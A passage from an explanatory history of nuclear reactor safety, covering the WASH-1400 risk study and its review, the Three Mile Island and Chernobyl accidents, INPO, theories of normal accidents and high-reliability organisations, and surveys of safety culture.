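| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest number calculated | about 1 in a billion |

Most core melts would do the public little harm, and only about one in 150 would kill ten or more people within a year. But if 100 reactors each ran for 40 years, these figures would give a chance of nearly one in five that at least one core melted. The team also concluded that only accidents that melted the core, all of which belonged to Class 9, contributed much to the public's risk. Environmental reports, which discussed only the other eight classes, therefore left out most of that risk.

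The large pipe break at the centre of the old maximum credible accident mattered much less than expected. In the pressurised-water reactor, breaks more than six inches across led to a core melt about 3 times in a million reactor-years. Breaks between half an inch and two inches across did so about 20 times in a million reactor-years, because they were more likely and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable.

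The analysis also found a cheap way to make the pressurised-water reactor safer. Two valves in a row kept high-pressure reactor water out of a low-pressure cooling system whose pipes led outside the containment. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the other then broke, the water would escape, bypassing the containment. This sequence dominated the reactor's risk of large releases. Testing the valves every month would make it about 20 times less likely.

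The study gave a partly physical reason why nothing worse could happen. The team looked for a process that could throw the whole core out of the containment and found none with enough energy. They also argued that even such an ejection would release no more than category 1, in which half the core is already scattered as fine particles. This is a better reason than WASH-740 gave, though it applies to the release and not to the number of people in its path.

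The twelve-page executive summary was more reassuring. Its charts showed 100 reactors causing far fewer deaths than fires, dam failures and air crashes, and gave a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people the same probability as a meteorite strike that did so. The charts counted only people who died soon after the accident. A later passage gave cancer deaths per year, next to the much larger number that would occur anyway. The *Introductory Note* by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group critical of nuclear power, lists 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years and $14 billion in property damage for the worst accident. By these figures, the charts left out more than nine-tenths of the deaths from that accident.

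### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, including both critics and defenders of WASH-1400, to review the study under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that event trees and fault trees were sound methods, and that WASH-1400 gave the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They wanted the NRC to use these methods more, and complained that it still paid too little attention to small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, which WASH-1400 had found important.

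The reviewers could not tell whether the study's core melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were "greatly understated". Some of the study's assumptions exaggerated the risk. For instance, it gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Other assumptions made the risk look smaller, especially those about failures with a common cause.

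The earthquake estimate shows how weak that handling could be. A core melt would usually require two safety systems to fail. If an earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling each, the chance of losing both was one in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if they always happened together. Rasmussen's team had no data to choose between these figures, so it took their geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of 30 times either way, which covered nearly the whole range between them.

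The study was also weak on fires, which its draft had treated as unimportant. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, who was using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to foam packing, and the fire burned the cables of important safety equipment. Using that fire as its example, the team then estimated that fires might melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years, about a fifth of the rate from all other causes combined. It decided that this fell within the existing uncertainty and kept its conclusion. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes or accidents started by people contributed as little as the team claimed.

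They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own account of the review, the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. The reviewers were most critical of the executive summary, which they said described the report poorly and played down both the uncertainties and the full consequences of an accident.

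The industry partly disagreed with the review's verdict on the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the core melt estimate was probably about 12 times too high. The company had worked on WASH-1400 and so had a reputation to defend, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, titled *WASH-1400*, cites an industry report that conceded some understatement but disputed the word "greatly".

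In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, but it did not abandon the method. In its statement, as quoted by Nuclear Monitor, the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents" as reliable.

### What a probability adds, and what it can hide

The study's lasting value was in comparing accidents. A stated worst case directs attention to the largest imaginable accident, which for twenty years had meant a break in the largest pipe. No one found that small leaks and a pair of untested valves deserved more attention until the study put rough numbers on many accident sequences. Such rankings can remain valid even when the estimates contain large errors, provided that the errors affect all the sequences in much the same way.

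The total is harder to trust. When the study came out, reactors of these types had together run for about 200 years without a core melt. By the 3/N rule of thumb, this showed only that core melts probably happened less than once in 67 years of operation. The study's estimate of once in 20,000 years was 300 times lower, and the trees were the only basis for the lower figure. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by operating experience.

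The smallest probabilities are also the most sensitive to anything the analysts left out. Suppose they missed a type of accident that happens once in 10 million reactor-years and kills thousands of people. Adding it would hardly change the core melt estimate of one in 20,000, but it would make the chance of the worst accident about 100 times higher than the study's one in a billion. That figure was so low partly because of weather and wind direction, which the team knew fairly well. The rest depended on having found every important way in which a core could melt and a containment fail, and Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to prove that such a list was complete.

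The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major assessment, published in 1990, confirmed this. It reported several kinds of failure that analysts had missed or underrated in 1975, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps, as well as new ways for operators to recover. It advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

The study gave no probability for some causes of accidents. It left sabotage out of its totals because nobody knew how to estimate its probability, but still described the chance of a successful attack as low. It covered tidal waves in a few lines, rating the risk as negligible because coastal plants had to be designed for the largest waves that could be expected. The team did not calculate how often a larger wave might come.

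## Three Mile Island and the dispute over foreseeable accidents, 1979–1993

Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of WASH-1400's summary, a small leak at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, led to about half of a reactor's core melting. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error deserved more attention, but the industry had done little about either. Walker's history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), ranks the accident as the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The accident also started an argument among social scientists about whether the people who run such plants can foresee accidents.

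### How a small leak melted half the core

The reactor, Unit 2, was a pressurised-water design by Babcock & Wilcox and had been in commercial service for three months. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators take heat from the reactor's own cooling water, so that water became hotter and expanded. The rising pressure opened a relief valve, and seconds later the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open, and reactor water began escaping into a tank in the basement.

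A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open. No instrument showed the valve's actual position. The plant's owner had added the light a year earlier, after the same valve failed open during testing.

After two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. If the operators had left them alone, the core would almost certainly have survived. But the operators had no instrument that showed the water level in the core, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. They relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's pipes that keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above the water.

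The stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped, the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level gauge rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature could cause a damaging jump in pressure. Less than five minutes into the accident, they turned off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

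More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators also found that someone had left two valves closed, blocking the backup feedwater. They opened these after eight minutes, but the problem had distracted them. By 5.41 a.m. they had turned off all the main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The steam and water then separated, and the top of the core was soon dry. At 6.22 a supervisor who had just arrived closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which ended the leak. By then the fuel was overheating, and the crew did not restore steady cooling until the evening.

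About 20 tonnes of molten material flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the steel held. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding burned inside the containment that afternoon, and the containment held too. Nobody knew how much fuel had melted until engineers got cameras into the vessel several years later.

The plant released a large amount of xenon and krypton, gases that disperse without building up in the body, but only about 15 of the roughly 60 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the core. The AEC's old siting guidance had assumed that a share about 80 times larger would escape in the first two hours of a core melt. Most of the iodine stayed in the water. The average dose to people within 50 miles was about a hundredth of what they received from natural sources in a year. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people who had sued the plant's former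 owners. According to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a summary by the industry's trade body, the court found no evidence that they had received a dose large enough to affect their health.

The containment therefore worked as the AEC had assumed in 1962, even with half the core melted. But WASH-1400 had estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 years in total, so the estimate implied only a 2 per cent chance of a melt by then. The accident was evidence that the estimate was too low, but a single accident can't prove it.

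### The same leak at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the steam generators lost their feedwater at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant near Toledo, Ohio. The relief valve opened and stuck. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about twenty minutes, they worked out that the relief valve was open, and they closed the valve behind it. In a later catalogue of such events, the NRC traced the fault to a relay missing from the relief valve's control circuit.

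The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power with nearly new fuel, so it produced little decay heat and the core was unharmed. The event was a precursor, a milder event that shows how a later accident could happen. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, has since defended the crew at Three Mile Island in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

Several people saw the danger in what had happened at Davis-Besse. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to cut back the emergency pumps until they were sure the reactor was full of liquid water. Another department worried that this might overfill the system and asked a third to look into it, but the third had still not given a proper answer when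 the accident at Three Mile Island happened.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had separately worked out that the pressuriser gauge could mislead operators during a small leak. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed the agency for months about the Davis-Besse plant and got a meeting with two NRC commissioners six days before the accident. None of this information reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

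The NRC's catalogue, published in 1982, showed how much could be learned from records of minor events. Its analysts used the precursors of 1969–1979, including Three Mile Island, to estimate that severe core damage had occurred in American reactors at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times WASH-1400's estimate. The industry thought the new figure far too high, and three or four serious events accounted for most of the estimate. But the method had an advantage over fault trees because it started from combinations of failures that had actually happened, whether or not an analyst had thought of them.

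### From belief to conviction

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-person commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. It agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but blamed their training, their instructions, the layout of the control room and the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier events. It counted nine previous cases in which a relief valve of this type had stuck open.

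The commission also described how the industry had come to neglect such events. After plants had run for years without any sign of harm to the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". People who are convinced of this have little reason to follow up a memo about a stuck valve. Given the weaknesses it found, the commission thought an accident like this one had been "eventually inevitable".

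It also criticised the assumption, made by engineers and regulators, that a plant able to survive the standard design-basis accident, a break in the largest pipe, could survive any smaller leak. A large break empties the reactor too quickly for operators to respond, so designers had automated the response. A small leak develops over hours, which gives operators time to intervene, and they may intervene wrongly. The outcome then depends partly on what they believe is happening, so surviving the largest break did not prove that a plant would survive a smaller one.

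Accidents could therefore also have been ranked by how easily they could confuse the crew, rather than by the size of the hole, and the small leak would then have come above the broken pipe.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The commission told the industry to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations", and warned that complying with government rules did not guarantee safety. It wanted companies to set and enforce their own standards and to share lessons from their mishaps. By December 1979 the electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. They wanted to prevent another accident and hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

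*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is an account of INPO based on more than a hundred interviews. The title refers to the risk, shared by all the companies, that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others. According to Rees, many companies before 1979 had run their reactors like coal-fired power stations, and their managers did not appreciate how much more supervision a reactor needs.

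INPO sent teams of inspectors, including experienced staff from other companies, to spend about two weeks at each plant. They watched people work, compared what they saw with best practice elsewhere and graded the plant from 1 to 5. INPO also reviewed reports of unusual events from every plant and circulated the important ones, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

INPO had no legal power to fine a company or close a reactor. It relied on the companies' chief executives, whom it brought together once a year to hear how each plant had done. Rees calls this "management by embarrassment". If a plant's managers ignored INPO, it could go over their heads to the chief executive or the board. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, more than three times the owner's property insurance. The companies set up a mutual insurer that required its members to belong to INPO and later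 based its premiums partly on INPO's grades.

INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the problem extended to the company's senior management, and the top executives left. Rees treats this as a display of INPO's influence, but the episode also shows that INPO needed a regulator with the power to close a plant, since persuasion had failed while the reactor was still earning money.

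INPO kept its inspection reports and grades confidential, arguing that plant staff would not speak freely otherwise. In 1985 a group of industry leaders under Lelan Sillin recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. This was the only one of the group's recommendations that the companies rejected. An organisation founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent nine years suing for INPO's reports and lost for good in 1993. Rees obtained internal material only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, as a federal body, had to release documents on request.

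Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much INPO achieved. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement, while *Your Book Review* attributes a more than fourfold fall in the rate of nuclear events to probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC had also imposed hundreds of changes to equipment and training, and unexpected shutdowns cost owners money. Because these influences overlapped, their separate effects can't be determined from the trend. INPO probably helped, and some people have since proposed it as a model for AI companies.

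### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale who had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, doubted that better management would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

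The two features that matter in this theory are interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, a leak at the top of one tank made a gauge reading rise, and the crew took this as a sign of too much water. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Steps follow quickly in a fixed order, and people cannot stop the process while they think. Decay heat makes a reactor tightly coupled even after it shuts down.

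Perrow placed industries on a chart according to these features. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so an engineer can usually see how it might fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so problems there rarely spread quickly. Nuclear plants are both extremely complex and extremely tightly coupled. In such a system, several small failures can combine into what Perrow called a system accident before anyone understands them.

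Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new connections and new ways to fail, as the loose zirconium at the Fermi reactor had shown. Perrow did not think reorganising the staff would solve the problem either. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and strict obedience to rehearsed procedures, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, because its possible accidents were catastrophic and other sources of electricity were available.

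Perrow's two features are hard to measure, and the positions on his chart rest mostly on his own judgement. Three Mile Island is also an awkward main example for his theory. In 2001 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that ordinary management failures explained the accident, since the industry had received clear warnings and ignored them. Dunn's memo described the valve failure, the operators' mistake and the likely result, and proposed a remedy that would have cost almost nothing. This makes it harder to defend Perrow by arguing, as one could for many accidents, that companies produce thousands of memos about possible faults and only hindsight shows which one mattered.

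### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began by studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow: air traffic control, the electricity company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. All used complex and dangerous technology, yet had far fewer serious accidents than the researchers would have expected.

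In a 1987 article on carriers, the three described jets landing about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people. Much of the crew was barely out of school, and a large share changed every year. Yet the crews combined central control with local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible. In routine work they followed rank and written procedures. When operations sped up, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Several people listened to the same radio channels so that they could catch each other's mistakes.

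These organisations also rewarded people for reporting errors. In one often-told case, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew looked for the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

The Berkeley group had chosen organisations with good records, so it could not tell how many others with the same habits had disasters. Carriers also get a lot of practice, because they land aircraft thousands of times a year and a mistake usually destroys one plane at most. A reactor crew may work for decades without seeing a damaged core, so it has to learn about severe accidents from simulators, calculations and incidents at other plants.

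### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the American military's control of nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, and the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Because the case seemed to favour the high-reliability view, finding dangerous interactions there would strongly support Perrow.

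Sagan searched declassified records and interviewed former officers, and found many close calls involving nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm also went off at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, it was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

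In another case, a safeguard created a danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber, which carried four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. Had it hit the base, commanders could have lost the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it at the same moment, and the loss might have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this common-cause failure.

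The military often learned little from these events. Officers had careers and budgets to protect, so they played down mistakes, blamed individuals or classified the details. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory better, but he emphasised these conflicts of interest more than Perrow had. In a 1994 exchange, La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, and that Sagan had turned its observations into a theory it did not hold.

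Near misses are hard for either side to use as evidence. The officer's intervention at Volk Field can be taken as evidence that the system was one step from disaster or that its people caught the error in time. Long periods without accidents do not refute Perrow's theory either, because Perrow expected them to be rare, and after an accident an admirer of high-reliability organisations can always say that the organisation involved was not one. Sagan's findings about reporting are the most useful part of the book for judging operators, because they do not depend on how close any event came to war.

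### Whether an operator can list its accidents

Perrow's theory implies that any list of accidents for a complex, tightly coupled plant will be incomplete, and the arithmetic partly supports this. By Wellock's count, a plant has about 20,000 safety components, which form 200 million possible pairs and more than a trillion groups of three. Analysts can't examine every combination, but they don't need to, because a fault tree groups failures by their effect on the plant. Every combination that lets water out through a small opening, for example, counts as a small leak. WASH-1400 covered such leaks but gave much less attention to the possibility that operators would turn off working pumps because of a misleading gauge reading.

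The high-reliability studies suggest that a list of foreseeable accidents can keep improving if people report small errors and someone acts on them. They also suggest that the list matters less, since a well-trained crew can sometimes handle an accident that isn't on it. On this view, an outsider judging an operator should ask how long the list is and how it has changed since the last mishap.

Sagan adds that an operator may know an accident is possible and still leave it off the list. An internal Babcock & Wilcox memo described the small leak thirteen months before Three Mile Island. The company's failure to issue a warning was mostly due to confusion, but a company that expects a warning to lose it money or embarrass it has a further reason not to write one.

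Davis-Besse had another narrow escape on 9 June 1985, more than five years after INPO began work, and a further one in 2002. As *Your Book Review* retells Wellock's account of the 1985 event, the plant lost its main and auxiliary feedwater, and twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within about twenty minutes. The relief valve opened and closed three times and then stuck open, as it had in 1977. No procedure covered the whole combination of failures. Two operators broke the plant's rule against running to reach the locked pump rooms with a ring of keys, and restarted the pumps by hand.

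## Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture, 1986–2014

In 1985, the operators who restarted the pumps at Davis-Besse saved their reactor partly by breaking a rule. Less than a year later, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Soviet officials blamed the operators for breaking rules. International experts largely accepted this explanation and added that the plant had needed a "nuclear safety culture". They later withdrew much of the blame but continued to use the term, and the nuclear industry has used it ever since.

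### Steam, graphite and slow control rods

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that boils water in about 1,700 separate tubes running through a huge stack of graphite. In most American reactors, water slows the neutrons, so boiling reduces the power. In an RBMK, the graphite slows the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbs some of them. When more water turns to steam, fewer neutrons are absorbed, so the power tends to rise and the extra heat makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient ("void" means steam bubbles).

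Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. In an RBMK with well-used fuel, about 0.005 of the neutrons emerge seconds after the atoms split, and operators can control the reactor only because the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons. If the reactivity rises above 0.005, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply many times within a second. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), each extra per cent of steam in such a core added 0.0002 to 0.00025 to the reactivity, so boiling all the water would add 0.02 to 0.025, four to five times that threshold.

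At high power the reactor stayed stable because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons. Below about 20 per cent of full power, the effect of the steam could outweigh that of the fuel and make the reactor unstable.

The control rods also had a flaw that could make an emergency shutdown begin by raising the power. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, which increased the reactivity there for a few seconds. At the rods' top speed of 0.4 metres per second, the graphite took about three seconds to replace the water. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, compared with two to four in an American reactor.

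### The test

The accident happened during a test of a safety improvement. Engineers wanted to know whether, if the plant lost its outside electricity, the still-spinning turbine could power the pumps for 40 to 50 seconds while the diesel generators started. Earlier attempts had failed. The staff regarded the test as an electrical matter that did not affect the reactor, and left it to electrical specialists. Unit 4 was the most successful RBMK in the country, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

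The operators began reducing power early on 25 April. When they reached half power, the grid controller asked them to keep generating, which they did for about ten hours. They resumed the reduction late that evening, aiming for 700 to 1,000 MW of heat, but the power dropped to 30 MW. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core and holding the power down. The operators could raise it only to 200 MW, about 6 per cent of full power, and had to pull out most of the control rods to do it.

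Removing the rods made the void coefficient more positive and put the graphite in the worst possible position. The operators then switched on two more pumps, bringing the total to eight. The core filled with fast-flowing water that was close to boiling but contained very little steam, so even a small loss of flow could produce a lot of steam.

At 1.23 a.m. the operators cut the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it powered slowed, and more of the cooling water boiled. Thirty-six seconds later someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. By Soviet calculations, the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds. The fuel shattered and instantly turned the water around it to steam. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two broken tubes, but many more broke. The pressure lifted the reactor's lid, which weighed at least 1,000 tonnes, and tore the remaining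 tubes apart. A single power surge had destroyed the fuel, the tubes and the enclosure almost at once.

The explosion killed two workers, and radiation sickness killed another 28 people within weeks, according to *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a page by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. UN scientists attribute about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal. Estimates that assume small doses also cause some cancers put the eventual deaths in the thousands. The authorities moved 135,000 people out of the surrounding area. A worst-case analysis that counted only early deaths would have made Chernobyl look about a hundred times less severe than the largest accident in WASH-1400.

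The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which later described the four barriers, called Chernobyl "almost a 'worst' case", but it estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the core's caesium had stayed at the plant.

### Two verdicts on the operators

In August 1986 Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. INSAG wrote its report, INSAG-1, the following week. INSAG-1 concluded that errors and "wilful violations" of procedure were the major factors, although it recognised that the reactor's design had made their effects much worse. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

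The Soviet scientists had not mentioned the flaw in the rods. Some Western analysts then found that steam alone did not easily reproduce the power surge, went looking for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Two Soviet commissions later re-examined the accident, and INSAG used their findings in its revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, which corrected many of the original charges:

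| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW, against the rules | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
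| They ran all eight pumps | No rule forbade this, but the flow through some pumps was too high |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, but they did not know how dangerous this was |

The third row changed because an automatic shutdown would have inserted the same rods, sending the same graphite into the same water. In 1986 INSAG also said the operators should have shut the reactor down at once when a printout showed too few rods in the core. According to the later account, that could also have set off the explosion. Operators had learned to treat the minimum number of rods as a way to keep the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated how many rods were in the core was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

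Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in 1983. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused that accident.

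These failures resemble what happened to Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island. The Soviet case is worse because the RBMK's designer accepted that the rods needed changing, whereas Babcock & Wilcox never settled whether Dunn was right.

INSAG faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping, when they could not reach the planned power. It called this the most reprehensible thing they did. INSAG left open what had started the power surge and thought it hardly mattered which weakness came first, because a failed pump or a broken tube could have caused much the same accident.

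Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, thought INSAG was still too hard on the staff. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995), he rejected the claim that the extra pumps had brought the water in the core close to boiling and made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he had also been right about much of it. One of the people behind the Soviet reappraisal told Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had made a leading Soviet nuclear institution arrogant.

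### What INSAG meant by safety culture

INSAG used the phrase "safety culture" in 1986 without defining it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by ...".

The definition covers more than attitudes, and INSAG made demands of governments as well as companies. It said governments should give regulators enough money and power, and protect them from interference. It also called on company leaders to publish a policy that puts safety above production when the two conflict, pay for enough trained staff, and set up an internal safety unit that reports to senior management.

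Managers should make sure people understand both the procedures and the consequences of mistakes. They should not base bonuses on output alone. They should treat errors mainly as something to learn from, and punish gross negligence without making people afraid to report mistakes.

According to INSAG, individuals need a questioning attitude, a careful approach and good communication. Before starting a job they should ask, among other things, what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. These are two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions about risk. INSAG left out the third, about likelihood, which a worker usually cannot answer before starting a job.

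INSAG expected every company to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore argued that attitudes have visible effects, and listed some that an outsider could check, such as the backlog of repairs and how long safety systems had been out of service. A later IAEA guide, *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), described three stages in the development of safety culture. In the first, a company follows safety rules because it has to. In the second, good safety performance becomes one of its own goals, and in the third it believes that it can always improve. The guide acknowledged that one organisation could show features of all three stages at once, which makes the scale hard to use for grading.

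### Good ratings and a hole in the vessel

By 2002 the idea of safety culture was popular but largely untested. In *Safety Culture*, a review for the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Sorensen (2002) described a "widespread belief" that safety culture contributed to safe operation. Sorensen wanted researchers to establish the link.

Two months later, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity next to one of them. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only the stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Designers had left a split in the vessel out of the design basis partly because they trusted regular inspections to catch damage, but inspections at Davis-Besse had missed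 this damage for years.

Workers had seen plenty of warning signs, including rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000 and rust and boric acid clogging the air filters, which they repeatedly changed. Yet the NRC's published performance indicators for the plant were all in the best of four bands. The owner's own investigation later blamed managers for putting production first and doing only the minimum regulators required.

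The case showed that a plant could score well on the performance indicators while its staff ignored a growing hole in the reactor vessel. But a single plant can't establish a correlation, and the indicators didn't measure culture.

### What the surveys predicted

The best American study is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). It compared the results of a survey by INPO, the industry's own inspection body, with records of how plants had performed. The researchers worked for the NRC and INPO, which gave them unusually good data and perhaps also a reason to hope for a positive result.

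In the summer of 2010 INPO sent the survey to 6,333 randomly chosen workers, and 2,876 gave usable answers. They came from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of those in the country. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. These are six of the correlations:

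| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints by workers to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Work injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

A negative correlation means that plants with higher survey scores had fewer problems. With 63 plants, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to 0.25 in either direction. The overall score had a stronger correlation than that with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. If there were no real link, we would expect about one of the 22 correlations to be that strong.

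The survey took place halfway through 2010, so only the 2011 figures can be used to test whether it predicted later results. The effects in 2011 were modest. A correlation of −0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in shutdowns. If both measures followed a normal distribution, a plant that scored in the lower half on the survey would have a 59 per cent chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns the following year, against 50 per cent by chance.

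Some of the results changed considerably from year to year. Workers' ratings of their training had the strongest link with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but the link shrank to −0.09 a year later. Almost everyone agreed that safety was their own responsibility, and this part of the survey, which averaged 6.54 out of 7, predicted very little.

A survey can also predict next year's problems without measuring their cause. Workers at a plant with a bad record know about it and may give the plant low scores for that reason. If the same old equipment then breaks again, the scores will appear to have predicted the failure. Morrow and colleagues accepted that their results could not prove cause and effect.

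None of the 11 measures counted serious accidents, which are too rare to study in this way. Several were the kind of NRC judgement on which Davis-Besse had scored well. The survey's agreement with those judgements is some evidence that both track ordinary performance, but it doesn't show that either would have revealed the cavity.

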